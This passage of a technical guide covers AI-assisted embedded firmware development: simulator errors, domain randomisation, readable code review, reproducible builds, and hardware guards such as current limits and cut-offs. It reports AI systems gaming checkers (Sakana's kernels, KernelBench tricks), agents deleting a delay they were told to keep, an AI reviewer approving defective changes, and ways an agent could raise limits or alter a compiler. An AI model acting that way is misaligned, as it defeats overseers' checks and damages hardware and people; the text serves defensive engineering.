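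Suppose 1,000 controllers would perform equally well on the real board, but the simulator's score for each one is off by a random amount. If these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 K, the controller with the best score will look about 0.32 K better than it really is. With a million controllers, the figure rises to about 0.49 K, even though the selected controller is no better on the real board.

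Errors that are always in the same direction are worse, because the search can exploit them repeatedly. Suppose the score rewards fast heating and the simulator leaves out the sensor's lag. A controller that heats at full power until the sensor reads 79.9 °C will score higher in simulation than one that stops at 75 °C, so the search will choose it. On the real board, with normal heat loss, the chosen controller overheats the block to about 82.5 °C, while the other takes it to 77.8 °C.

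Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran into a similar problem in February 2025. It had combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. It claimed that some were 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in how the test code handled memory, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In some cases, the flaw let kernels avoid the check for correct results. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, still considers some of the results impressive.

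The kernels were meant for real graphics processors, and the error was in the checker rather than in a simulated machine, but the search exploited it in the same way. A learning system also trains against its checker, so the developer has to test the checker as carefully as the emulator.

A kernel can even pass a test without doing anything. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this among the tricks its researchers have seen in tests of AI-written kernels. The checker read the result from memory that still held an earlier answer. The example board's simulator would have the same flaw if it kept the saved target temperature between runs, because firmware that saved nothing could then pass.

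A second set of tests can reveal such tricks if the learning system never sees it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* used this approach to study agents that repeatedly improved kernels and other code. If an agent's score rises on its own tests but not on the hidden ones, it is probably exploiting its tests. For the example board, the hidden test could be a second simulator, preferably one that somebody else built from the datasheets.

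Developers should also measure the gap on programs the learning system has chosen, because randomly selected programs would make the gap look too small. The programs in EmbedGym's comparison came from coding agents, which make relatively few attempts. Agreement could be much lower than 98.3% for a program picked by a search from a million candidates.

### Learning on one real chip

Training on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but the learned program may depend on the particular chip used. Thompson evolved a circuit on a Xilinx XC6216 chip to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal. The circuit succeeded after thousands of generations, without a clock or any external components (Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, 2021).

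This was surprising because a 1 kHz signal repeats every thousandth of a second, while the chip's cells react in billionths of a second. An engineer would normally use a clock to measure the longer time, but the evolved circuit had to get its timing from the physical behaviour of the cells.

The circuit used part of a 10 × 10 block of cells. Some cells had no connection to the working part of the circuit, yet the circuit performed worse when they were held at a constant value. They must have influenced the others in a way that the circuit diagram does not show, perhaps through the shared power supply.

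An ordinary simulation of the chip's logic includes no such route, so the evolved circuit would probably fail in it. It might also fail on another XC6216, because no two chips are physically identical. A developer who trains on one board should therefore test the result on several others.

The usual explanation for why no configuration could damage this chip is that each wire inside it gets its signal from a selector that connects only one source at a time. This prevents two outputs from driving the same wire in opposite directions, which can happen on the example board's sensor wire.

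### Run the same tests on both machines

To find differences, the developer runs the same binary on the simulated and real boards, with the same starting state and inputs. Each run produces a log of bus messages, pin changes and temperatures. The developer looks for the first difference between the logs, since it may have caused all the later ones. Some small differences are normal, so the developer has to decide beforehand which to ignore, such as 1 ms in the timing of a pin change or 0.5 K in temperature.

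The first test is best run with the heater disconnected and the sensor replaced by a signal source that sends the real board the same readings the simulated sensor produced. Any difference must then come from the instructions, the peripherals or their timing, and the test cannot overheat anything. Later tests connect the heater, on guarded hardware with its own thermometer and cut-out.

The number of tests depends on how sure the developer needs to be. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of programs that pass in simulation fail on the board, about 300 of them must all work there. If 1% did fail, the chance of 300 working in a row would be only about 5% (0.99^300). If each test needs a ten-minute run and 20 minutes of cooling, 300 tests take 150 hours on one board. Developers of a small product will usually accept a weaker claim and rely more on physical protections.

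### Vary the numbers in the simulation

Even a model that matches one board will not match every board exactly. Developers can allow for this by changing the model's numbers at random for each training run, a method known as domain randomisation. The learning system cannot then rely on one exact heat loss or sensor lag. For the example board, the developer might choose these ranges:

| Number in the model | Value on one board | Range in training |
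|---|---|---|
| Heater power | 40 W | 36 to 44 W |
| Heat loss per kelvin above room temperature | 0.3 W | 0.1 to 0.5 W |
| Sensor lag | 10 s | 5 to 15 s |
| Constant error in the sensor | 0 K | −1 to +1 K |
| Room temperature | 25 °C | 15 to 35 °C |
| Time to store a setting | 5 ms | 2 to 10 ms |

Wider ranges make the controller more cautious. With a 44 W heater and a 15-second lag, the reading can be 44 / 90 × 15 ≈ 7.3 K too low, and the sensor's constant error can add another 1 K. A controller that heats at full power up to a fixed reading has to stop at about 71.7 °C instead of 75.6 °C to be safe on every such board. A better controller would reduce the power as it approached the target, because at half power the block warms half as fast and the lag soon causes only half the error.

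The developer also has to decide how to combine the scores from different runs. If only one simulated board in 50 has a very slow sensor, a controller that overheats that board may still have the best average score. The developer should therefore reject any controller that causes damage in even one run.

Randomisation helps only with numbers that are already in the model. If the model has no sensor lag, varying the heat loss will not prepare a controller for a slow sensor. For unpredictable instructions, stopping the run is better and simpler than having the simulator choose a different permitted result each time.

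### Correct the model from measurements

Some of the numbers are easy to measure. To find the heat loss, the developer warms the block, switches off the heater and records how fast it cools. Suppose the reading falls from 60 °C to 50 °C in 100 seconds in a room at 25 °C. The difference from room temperature has fallen from 35 K to 25 K, so the heat loss is

90 × ln(35 / 25) / 100 ≈ 0.30 W per kelvin

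The sensor's lag hardly affects this result, because it delays both readings by about the same time.

To measure the lag, the developer presses a sensor at room temperature (25 °C) against a block held at 60 °C and times how long the reading takes to reach 47 °C. That time is the lag, because the reading covers about 63% of the temperature difference in one lag time.

The developer then has to test the corrected model on a measurement that wasn't used to correct it. With these numbers, the model predicts that the sensor will reach 60 °C after a little over 100 seconds at full power, starting at 25 °C. If the real board takes 120 seconds, the model is still wrong. The heater may be weaker than labelled, or it may itself take time to warm up. Adjusting the heat loss until this one curve fits would hide the real cause and give wrong predictions at other temperatures.

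After correcting the model, the developer trains the learning system again and compares how its new best programs run on both machines. Those programs may exploit a different error, so this can take several rounds. Alternatively, Douglas suggests taking the controller trained in simulation and training it further on the real device. It already behaves roughly as intended, so it needs less training there and puts less stress on the hardware. But each attempt is still a live run, and the controller may adapt to the quirks of that one device, as Thompson's circuit did.

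## Keep the code readable enough for a person to check

Running the same tests on the simulated and real boards shows only what the program does during those tests. A program may contain a write that happens only after a month, or only when a sensor fails. A person can find that write by reading the code, without waiting for it to happen. The audit depends on this, so the learning system has to produce code a person can follow.

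### What a reviewer must be able to do

Code can look simple and still be unsafe. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that code from three language models, now outdated, was generally simpler and more repetitive than code from human developers, but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities.

Code is readable enough to audit if a reviewer can trace every hardware write to a documented purpose, find a limit for every loop and output, and rebuild the exact binary.

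To trace a write, the reviewer looks up the register in the datasheet, checks what each bit does and works out why the program needs the write. This is easy if all the writes are in one file and use fixed addresses. If the program calculates an address while running, the reviewer has to work out every value the calculation could produce.

A missing loop limit can be as harmful as a wrong write. Sensor drivers often wait in a loop until a reading is ready. If the sensor has come loose, the loop never ends, and a heater that was on stays on. On the example board, that overheats a 70 °C block in 23 seconds. A safe version gives up after a fixed number of checks and switches the heater off. The C coding standard from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires an upper limit on every loop that should end, in a form that a checking tool can confirm. It exempts the loop that handles a task's incoming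 requests for as long as the program runs, but programmers must mark that loop with a comment.

### Choose what the learning system delivers

The developer should choose the form of the output before training starts, because it is much harder to make a finished program readable.

| Output | What the reviewer checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine code | Every instruction, without names or comments | The disassembler may misread it |
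| C or Rust source | Every line and every register write | A wrong bit compiles without an error |
| Calls to a small typed interface | The calls; the code behind them only once | Permitted calls in a harmful order |
| Rules | Each condition and action, and which rule has priority | Rules that conflict |
| Neural controller | Inputs, outputs and test results | A bad output for an untested input |

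Rust has an advantage over C for this work. Its compiler rejects many memory errors, and code that writes directly to a register address has to be in a block marked "unsafe", so a reviewer can search for that word. (Libraries often contain such blocks, so the search has to include them.)

The three-function language that prevents the learning system from accessing the example board's registers is a small interface. If the interface is typed, degrees and raw sensor values can have different types, so that the compiler rejects a program that confuses them.

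Rules are even easier to read. WireClaw, a program for the ESP32 microcontroller, uses a language model to turn a request in plain English into a fixed rule. The device stores the rule and runs it without the model, even when offline. A reviewer can check a rule such as "below 60 °C, turn the heater on" in seconds. Several rules together are harder to check. If another rule turns the heater off when a window is open, whether the heater runs at 55 °C with the window open depends on which rule has priority.

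A person cannot check a neural controller by reading it. A small one with two inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output contains 4,417 numbers, and a reader cannot tell from them what the controller will do at 70 °C. With so few inputs, the developer can test every case instead. If the sensor has 1,001 possible readings and the target can be any whole degree from 20 to 70, testing all 51,051 combinations takes about five seconds at 10,000 a second. With six inputs of 1,000 values each, there are 10^18 combinations, which would take over 30,000 years to test at a million a second. A controller that remembers earlier readings has the same problem, because each stored reading counts as another input.

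### Turn a trained controller into a readable program

A developer who already has a good neural controller can search for a readable program that behaves like it. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a car in a racing simulator. They first wrote a template allowing only programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller calculates its output from the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing.

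The search starts with a program that fits the template. It generates similar programs and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's in a set of recorded situations. It then lets this program drive and adds the situations that arise to the set. This step is necessary because a poor program may steer towards a wall that the network never came near. The search repeats these steps until the program's driving score stops improving.

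The resulting program for acceleration is a single if-then-else statement that uses only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for one engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and a slightly lower one otherwise. A reader can see this at once but can't tell why one of the multipliers is 48.79. The programs performed less well than the network, but they drove more smoothly and coped better with unfamiliar tracks.

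Performance is lower partly because a network can follow a policy that the template cannot express. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) calls this the representation gap, and describes a method that limits it by keeping the network close to what the program can imitate. According to *DiPRL* (2026), performance can also fall when a method trains a mixture of programs and then deletes some that would have done better than those that take their place.

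Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, measured the financial loss from using a readable controller instead of a neural one. A European wind farm can face charges when its output differs from its schedule, and a controller can reduce them by lowering the output at the right moments. In a simulation with real data from a Belgian wind farm, the neural controller cut these charges by 93%, the readable version by 82%, and a simple price threshold, which the industry often uses, by 54%.

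The readable controller adds up separate effects, each of which an expert can inspect as a curve or a coloured map. This inspection revealed a flaw in an early version, which pushed the output further in whichever direction it had already drifted from the schedule. That makes sense if the controller caused the drift on purpose, but a bad wind forecast can cause it too. Bruninx and colleagues restricted the effect to times when the controller was deliberately holding the output down. Keeping only effects that an expert could justify lowered the saving from 89% to about 80%, and giving valuable decisions more weight in training brought it back to 82%.

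The loss depends on the task. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) turned neural controllers into ordered lists of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. Nine rules were enough for a grid world where an agent has to find a key and open a door. The rules also worked on larger and smaller grids because they referred to the key and the door instead of fixed positions.

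In CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the rules never beat the best decision trees in 15 runs. Each rule covers a rectangular range of inputs, so following a slanted boundary takes many small rectangles. If each input has 20 divisions, the number of rules is on the order of 20 with two inputs, which a person can read, and 8,000 with four, which is too many.

Language models can also write the control program directly. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), they repeatedly tested and revised programs for 27 simulated control tasks. Programs by the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.656 for neural controllers trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The lead was smaller on tasks with continuous outputs, such as motor power (0.633 against 0.603). The researchers trained each neural controller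 only once, for at most a million steps, so longer training might reverse the result. Still, developers no longer have to assume that readable code will perform worse. The example board has few inputs, so it makes sense to ask for a program from the start.

### Review a driver line by line

Suppose a coding agent has written a short driver for the example board. The microcontroller's invented datasheet describes two registers:

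| Register and address | Bit | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN_DIR, 0x40 | 2, sensor wire | Input | Output |
| PIN_DIR, 0x40 | 5, heater | Input | Output |
| PIN_OUT, 0x44 | 2, sensor wire | 0 V if an output | 3.3 V if an output |
| PIN_OUT, 0x44 | 5, heater | Off | On |
| Both | All others | Always write 0 | Reserved |

The agent's code is as follows:

```c
 1  #define PIN_DIR (*(volatile uint8_t *)0x40)
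 2  #define PIN_OUT (*(volatile uint8_t *)0x44)
 3
 4  void setup(void) {
 5      PIN_OUT = 0x00;                 /* heater off */
 6      PIN_DIR = 0x24;                 /* heater pin is an output */
 7  }
 8
 9  void control(int target) {          /* runs 100 times a second */
10      if (target > 70) target = 70;
11      if (read_temperature() < target) PIN_OUT = 0x20;
12      else                             PIN_OUT = 0x00;
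13      save_target(target);
14  }
```

Lines 1 and 2 name the two registers, and the addresses match the datasheet. Line 5 sets the heater to off before line 6 turns its pin into an output, which is the right order.

The value in line 6 is wrong. The hexadecimal number 0x24 is 00100100 in binary, so bits 2 and 5 are set, counting from zero at the right. Bit 5 makes the heater pin an output, as the comment explains, but bit 2 also makes the pin on the sensor wire an output. Because line 5 has set that pin to 0 V, up to 66 mA flows through both chips whenever the sensor sends 3.3 V. The correct value is 0x20. Testing might not reveal the error right away. With equal resistances on both sides, the wire would sit at about 1.65 V, which the microcontroller might read as either 0 or 1, so some readings could still be right.

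Line 10 limits the target to 70 °C. Full-power heating is safe on every board in the simulated range if it stops by 71.7 °C. Lines 11 and 12 write only the heater bit. Since the function runs 100 times a second, the heater can switch on and off at most 50 times a second, far below the limit of 37,500. The reviewer also has to read the two functions that this code calls. We assume that `read_temperature` stops waiting after 5 ms and returns 999 if the sensor fails, which makes line 12 turn the heater off.

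Line 13 saves the target each time the function runs, which would use up the settings memory's rated life in under 17 minutes. The obvious correction is to save the target only when it changes. But this still sets no limit, because a fault elsewhere could switch between two targets on every call. A better version also limits how often the program can write:

```c
13      if (target != saved && minutes >= 60) {
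14          save_target(target);
15          saved = target;
16          minutes = 0;
17      }
```

The program can now make at most 24 writes a day, so the memory should last at least 11 years. At startup, the program has to load `saved` from the memory and set `minutes` to 0. If `minutes` started at 60, a board that kept restarting could write again after every restart. However, the board may not keep a new target if it loses power within an hour of the last write.

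The simulated board checks for excess current and repeated writes. If either fault reaches the audit, the developer should also find out why the simulator didn't catch it.

A reviewer without the datasheet would have had little chance of finding the wrong bit, because the code is consistent with its own comments. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports on AI reviewers that examined Python functions with one planted bug each. When correctness depended on an unwritten convention of the field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. One function used the wrong interpolation method, but all five AI reviews of it complained about a sorting assumption instead and declared the code correct. Five functions are a small sample, but the results suggest giving every reviewer, human or AI, the relevant page of the datasheet.

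### Check that the binary matches the source

The reviewer approves source code, but the board runs a binary, and the two can differ without anyone intending it. A developer may flash an old file. A C compiler may reorder writes or leave out ones that seem unnecessary. The word `volatile` in lines 1 and 2 of the driver prevents the compiler from doing either. Without it, the compiler could swap lines 5 and 6, making the heater pin an output before the program has set it to off.

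The difference can also be deliberate. In 2024, a developer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program that most Linux systems include. The attacker had become one of the project's maintainers and hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data. A script extracted the code during the build, but part of that script was only in the release package and not in the public repository, so someone who read the program's source there would have found nothing wrong.

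Reproducible builds make such differences visible. Two people compile the same source on separate computers and should get byte-for-byte identical binaries. Ordinary builds often differ because the tools add the date or a folder name to the binary, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. The developer has to keep the compiler version, date, paths and file order the same for both builds. Each person then calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any byte of the file changes, and they compare hashes. The developer also reads the image back from the board and checks that it has the same hash.

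Two matching binaries can share a fault if the same bad compiler produced them. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a back door to the login program. It also adds the code that does this to any new compiler it builds, even from clean source code. A coding agent that controls the build computer could change the compiler, by accident or on purpose, so the second build should run on a computer the agent cannot reach.

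### Code too dense to read

Some learning systems work directly on machine instructions because small speedups matter in code that runs billions of times. STOKE, a program that researchers at Stanford University presented in 2013, makes random changes to a short piece of machine code. It scores each version by how wrong its outputs are on a set of tests and by its estimated running time. On one multiplication routine for cryptography, it found a version 16 instructions shorter and about 1.6 times as fast as the best one the compiler produced.

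AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, used reinforcement learning to find faster routines for sorting a few numbers. In one routine, it found a way to get the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, by comparing only A and B. This works because an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. A reviewer who checked the comparison without that earlier step would probably have rejected it as a mistake.

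Tests can settle the question for such a small routine, because five different numbers have only 120 possible orders. For most programs, the developer needs an equivalence checker, which treats the inputs as unknowns and turns the old and new programs into formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for an input that gives different outputs. If the solver proves that none exists, the two programs are equivalent.

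Suppose an optimiser changes how the example board averages two raw sensor readings, a and b, from a + (b − a) / 2 to (a + b) / 2. Both formulas are correct in ordinary arithmetic, but if both readings are 20,000, their sum of 40,000 doesn't fit in a signed 16-bit integer and usually becomes −25,536, which gives an average of −12,768. An equivalence checker would find such a case even if no test included large readings.

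Loops are hard for equivalence checkers to handle because each pass adds to the formula. Many checkers cover only a fixed number of passes and could miss a difference that appears later. LLM-Vectorizer, presented in 2025, used a language model to rewrite loops so that the processor handles several values at once. On a standard set of test programs, an equivalence checker confirmed that 38.2% of the rewritten loops matched the originals. Some of the rest may have been correct but too difficult to check. SuperCoder, also from 2025, trained a language model to speed up machine code in readable form but judged correctness by running tests.

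A checker for device code also has to compare every register write, including its order and timing, because turning a heater on for a minute and then off leaves the register in the same state as never turning it on. The most practical approach is to keep a slow, readable version of each routine for a person to review, and to have the checker compare the fast version with it.

The supplier of the code can also provide a proof that it is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this method, proof-carrying code, in 1996 for programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. The recipient first publishes the safety rules. A tool on the recipient's computer then reads the program and produces a formula that is true only if the program obeys those rules. The supplier provides a proof of the formula, and a small checker verifies each step. A proof is easy to check even when it was hard to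 find. The method suits a language model well because the checker rejects any faulty proof.

Any such proof applies only to the machine in the model. A proof based on the RISC-V manual would not have revealed GhostWrite, because T-Head's C910 processor does not follow the manual. A model can also be wrong about physical behaviour. Suppose someone proves that the heater on the example board switches off at a reading of 75 °C, and calculates from a ten-second sensor lag that the block stays below 80 °C. If the heater gives 44 W and the lag is actually 15 seconds, the block could reach about 82 °C even though the proof is valid.

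### How much reviewers miss

Readable code helps only if somebody reads it carefully. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 150 people, most of them experienced developers, reviewed code for a web application. The code contained two planted security faults: an error message that revealed private data and an outdated method of protecting passwords. Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, 3% found the first fault and 21% found the second. Among those told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the code.

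Reviewers of device code should therefore use the damage list to know which kinds of damage to look for. But a single reviewer is not enough. If each one has a 46% chance of finding a fault, two working independently have a 71% chance, and it takes five to reach 95%. The real chances are lower, because people tend to overlook the same things.

Coding agents make the problem worse by producing code faster than people can read it. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need more than 25 hours to read the kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for Suiche in 38 minutes.

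He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

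The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. It is also less reassuring for hardware, because undoing a bad change does not repair a burnt-out transistor.

Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large company. Of those asked, 60% said they received overly large changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% said less often. Reviews that were less thorough than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Code authors were also more often unable to explain their own changes. One reviewer said he could no longer go easier on colleagues with a good record, because he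 didn't know how much of the code they had written or checked themselves.

AI reviewers help, but not enough to replace a person. Most respondents who had used them thought they improved the quality and speed of reviews, but users did not find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads may have led people to start using AI. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes at one setting, including 16 whose defects it had described in its review. It may have treated the affected behaviour as something the task did not require. Developers should therefore read an AI reviewer's comments even when it approves the code.

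The most reliable way to keep code checkable is to give reviewers less of it to read. A person can review a 14-line driver for a heater controller several times in an hour. If an agent submits 5,000 lines for the same controller, the developer should send them back before the audit begins.

### Could larger AI systems be readable too?

A 2024 proposal called constructability would extend readable code to AI systems in general. Language models would write an AI system as plain code and improve it through small changes, each of which people and tools would check. Small neural networks would remain only for tasks that plain code can't yet handle. Reviewers could then see what the system can do and remove dangerous skills before anyone used it.

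The proposal's best example is the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, it had become much stronger while its code stayed about the same length. But chess has exact rules. A prototype for recognising a type of flower was right for only 76% of images, compared with 92% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for guessing.

Scale is a bigger difficulty. The proposal's rough estimate for a very capable system is 100 million lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 280 working years to read them once. The proposal relies partly on AI reviewers, but these can miss faults or approve code they have just criticised. A capable model might also hide something in the code on purpose. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write harmful code that looked innocent, and the winning entries were short enough to read in a few minutes.

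The guaranteed-safe AI programme relies on proofs instead. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call for three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that tests alone cannot show that a powerful system is safe, because testers may overlook a serious fault and conditions may change after the tests. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but with better engineering theory the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

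Supporters of constructability object that such a proof needs an extremely accurate and detailed model of reality. Skalse and colleagues want the model to include uncertainty, even where nobody can put a probability on it. The proof would then rest on fewer unjustified assumptions, but somebody still has to decide what the model may leave out. The example board's heat equation is a single line, yet getting the sensor lag right still took measurements on a real board. A model of how an AI system affects people would be far harder to check.

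Both approaches are practical for a heater controller, where the code is short and the model is simple. A reviewer can read all of the code, and a checker can prove that it never writes to a forbidden register. Neither approach has yet worked for a large general-purpose AI system. Until one does, developers get more from both by using them on the small programs that control dangerous parts.

Developers can also test whether people understand the code they approve. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects were writing fewer comments per line of code as output grew. They propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can, work on it would stop until somebody does. An audit of the example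 board would take a few minutes. The auditor could ask why line 6 needs 0x20 instead of 0x24, and which line turns the heater off if the sensor wire breaks.

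## Guard the hardware during the first live runs

Code that has passed the audit may still contain an unnoticed fault, so the developer guards the real board before running the code on it. The developer starts with an expendable board and an image that can restore it, then adds a current-limited power supply, followed by write protection for the memories and a separate cut-off for the heater. Any of these guards can fail, so the developer tests each one with firmware that is known to work. The new code then runs, at first for only a few seconds.

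### An expendable board and a recovery image

The first board should be cheap to replace but have the same parts as the product. A substitute part can hide a fault, as the clone compass chip did in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. No switch can guard against some entries in the damage list, such as the example board's protection bits, so the only protection is an expendable board. A cheap board can still burn someone, so it needs the same cut-off as an expensive one.

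The recovery image is a copy of the bootloader, the firmware and the settings memory. The developer should restore it once before the first live run by flashing a harmless test program, writing the copy back through the programming port, comparing hashes and starting the board. That way, the developer finds out while the board still works if the copy is incomplete or the programming device doesn't fit the port. The copy must come from the same board, because another board's calibration values could make this one misread the temperature.

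Recovery may also need someone at the bench. Some drone autopilots have a second processor that often gets new firmware along with the main one. ArduPilot's *Forcing a flash of the IOMCU processor* explains that this update occasionally fails, and the board may then keep repeating the start of its update tone. Holding down the safety switch while turning on the power sometimes forces the update to finish. An agent working alone overnight could not hold the switch, and because this doesn't always work, the developer also needs a spare board.

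### A supply that limits the current

A bench supply can limit the current a board draws by lowering its output voltage. Suppose the example board's microcontroller and sensor normally draw 20 mA. If two pins drive the sensor wire in opposite directions, a 40 mA limit leaves only about 20 mA for them, less than the 25 mA each pin can take. A 50 mA limit would leave 30 mA, which is too much.

The supply's current limit takes effect late because capacitors on the board store charge. The two pins and the rest of the board would draw 86 mA, and a 100 µF capacitor could provide the 46 mA above the limit for about two milliseconds before the voltage fell by 1 V. That might be long enough to damage a pin. The 330-ohm resistor in the sensor wire limits the current immediately, so the developer should fit it as well and use the supply mainly to catch faults missing from the damage list.

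The heater needs its own power supply. At an assumed 12 V, a 40 W heater draws 3.3 A and has a resistance of 3.6 ohms. If the developer limits the current to 1.1 A, the heater gives off at most 1.1² × 3.6 ≈ 4.4 W. Even a well-insulated block that loses only 0.1 W per kelvin would settle about 44 K above room temperature, or 69 °C in a room at 25 °C. The code could leave the heater on all night without the block reaching the 80 °C limit. Once the developer raises the current limit to allow full power, the supply no longer prevents overheating, because the heater's normal current is enough to cause it.

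Many bench supplies accept commands over USB. If the agent's computer can send those commands, the agent can raise the limit. Chen and Oswald exploited the same weakness in a server's voltage regulator. The developer should set the limit by hand and unplug the data cable.

### Write protection

The switch on the settings memory's write-protect pin prevents the code from wearing out the cells or changing the calibration. On some memory chips, the pin protects only part of the contents, or has no effect until a register bit enables it. The developer can check the protection by trying to write a harmless value to each part of the memory and reading it back. If the chip allows a hardware lock on the bootloader, that lock needs the same test.

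Write protection can also cause a fault. Firmware that waits for a successful save may wait forever when the memory is locked, perhaps with the heater on. The developer should therefore run the code in the simulated machine with the memory locked before trying it on the board.

### A cut-off that the code cannot remove

A learning system can delete a temperature limit inside the firmware, and may score higher if it does. Such a limit therefore does not count as an interlock. *Embedded Arena* (Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which agents had to reduce the power used by a small camera board with a MAX78000 microcontroller. Deep sleep can lock this chip's debugging port, so the original firmware waited two seconds after starting before it went to sleep. The agents were told not to remove this delay, but agents deleted it to save more power, which locked the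 board until someone reset it by hand.

The tasks in *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* test whether firmware handles outdated sensor readings and missed deadlines. Firmware that passes such tests will trip the cut-off less often, but the board still needs the cut-off in case the firmware is wrong.

The example board's cut-off should have its own temperature sensor, its own power supply and a relay in the heater's supply wire. The relay should need power to stay closed, so that a power failure disconnects the heater. The cut-off can still fail if the relay's contacts weld together or if the sensor comes off the block and measures the air. A separate timer that limits how long the heater can stay on helps if the sensor comes loose, provided the timer switches a second relay. To find a welded contact, the developer trips the cut-off before each series of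 runs.

### Where to set the trip point

Suppose the cut-off's sensor has the same 10-second lag as the board's own sensor. At full power, its reading can then be 4.4 K below the block's temperature. Suppose also that a small computer checks the reading and can take 10 seconds to open the relay. Without heat loss, the block warms by another 40 / 90 × 10 ≈ 4.4 K in that time. The cut-off therefore has to trip at a reading of

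80 − 4.4 − 4.4 = 71.2 °C

With normal heat loss, the block would peak at about 77 °C. The trip point is safe but inconvenient, because the controller's target can be as high as 70 °C. A small overshoot would disconnect the heater, and people tend to bypass a cut-off that keeps interrupting their work. A faster cut-off can have a higher trip point:

| Sensor lag | Reaction time | Allowance for both | Trip point | Margin above a 70 °C target |
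|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | 8.8 K | 71.2 °C | 1.2 K |
| 2 s | 10 s | 5.3 K | 74.7 °C | 4.7 K |
| 10 s | 1 s | 4.8 K | 75.2 °C | 5.2 K |
| 2 s | 1 s | 1.3 K | 78.7 °C | 8.7 K |

The reaction time is usually easier to improve. A comparator, a simple circuit that continuously compares the sensor's voltage with a fixed one, can open a relay in well under a second and has no software that could hang.

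These figures are for a 40 W heater and an accurate sensor. With a 44 W heater, a 15-second lag and a sensor that reads 1 K too low, the slow cut-off would need to trip at 66.8 °C, which rules out a 70 °C target. With a one-second reaction, the cut-off on the same board could be set to 71.2 °C. The developer should measure the lag and heater power of the actual board instead of relying on typical values.

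The calculation also assumes that heating stops when the relay opens, but the heating element is still hot and continues to warm the block. If the element stores 10 joules per kelvin and is 50 K hotter than the block, it can warm the block by another 5 K. To check for this, the developer sets the trip point to 50 °C, heats the block at full power with known firmware and watches a fast thermometer. The block should peak at no more than 58.8 °C with the slow cut-off. If it gets hotter, the developer lowers the final trip point by at least the excess.

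### The first short runs

The new code can now run, but the first runs should be too short or too weak to overheat the block even if the cut-off fails. A timer outside the board ends each run. The temperatures below assume that the block starts at 25 °C and loses no heat.

| Run | Heater supply | Duration | Highest possible temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disconnected | 10 seconds | 25 °C |
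| 2 | Limited to 4.4 W | 10 minutes | 54 °C |
| 3 | Full power | 60 seconds | 52 °C |
| 4 | Full power | 10 minutes | 80 °C, if the cut-off works |

The fourth run is the first to depend on the cut-off. Before the third run, someone has to check that the block has cooled, because if the cut-off failed, 60 seconds at full power would heat a 60 °C block to about 87 °C.

After each run, the developer switches off both supplies, reads back the firmware and settings, and compares them with the saved copies. An unexpected difference means the code wrote somewhere it should not have, even if the board seemed to work. The developer also compares the current and temperature logs with the simulator's predictions. The gate includes a required number of successful runs.

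### Who approves a flash

Each new image can remove every limit in the old one, so a person should approve it first. ZeroClaw requires this approval at every level of autonomy, and users cannot turn the requirement off. Its documentation also advises against giving the agent hardware tools on chat services such as Discord if strangers can message it there.

ZeroClaw's *feat(hardware): add RPi GPIO, Aardvark I2C/SPI/GPIO, and hardware plugin system* includes a tool that flashes the Raspberry Pi Pico, a small microcontroller board. The tool runs only if a value called "confirm" is true, but the language model sets that value itself, so the program that calls the tool has to get a person's approval. A developer who copied only the tool into another system would lose that protection.

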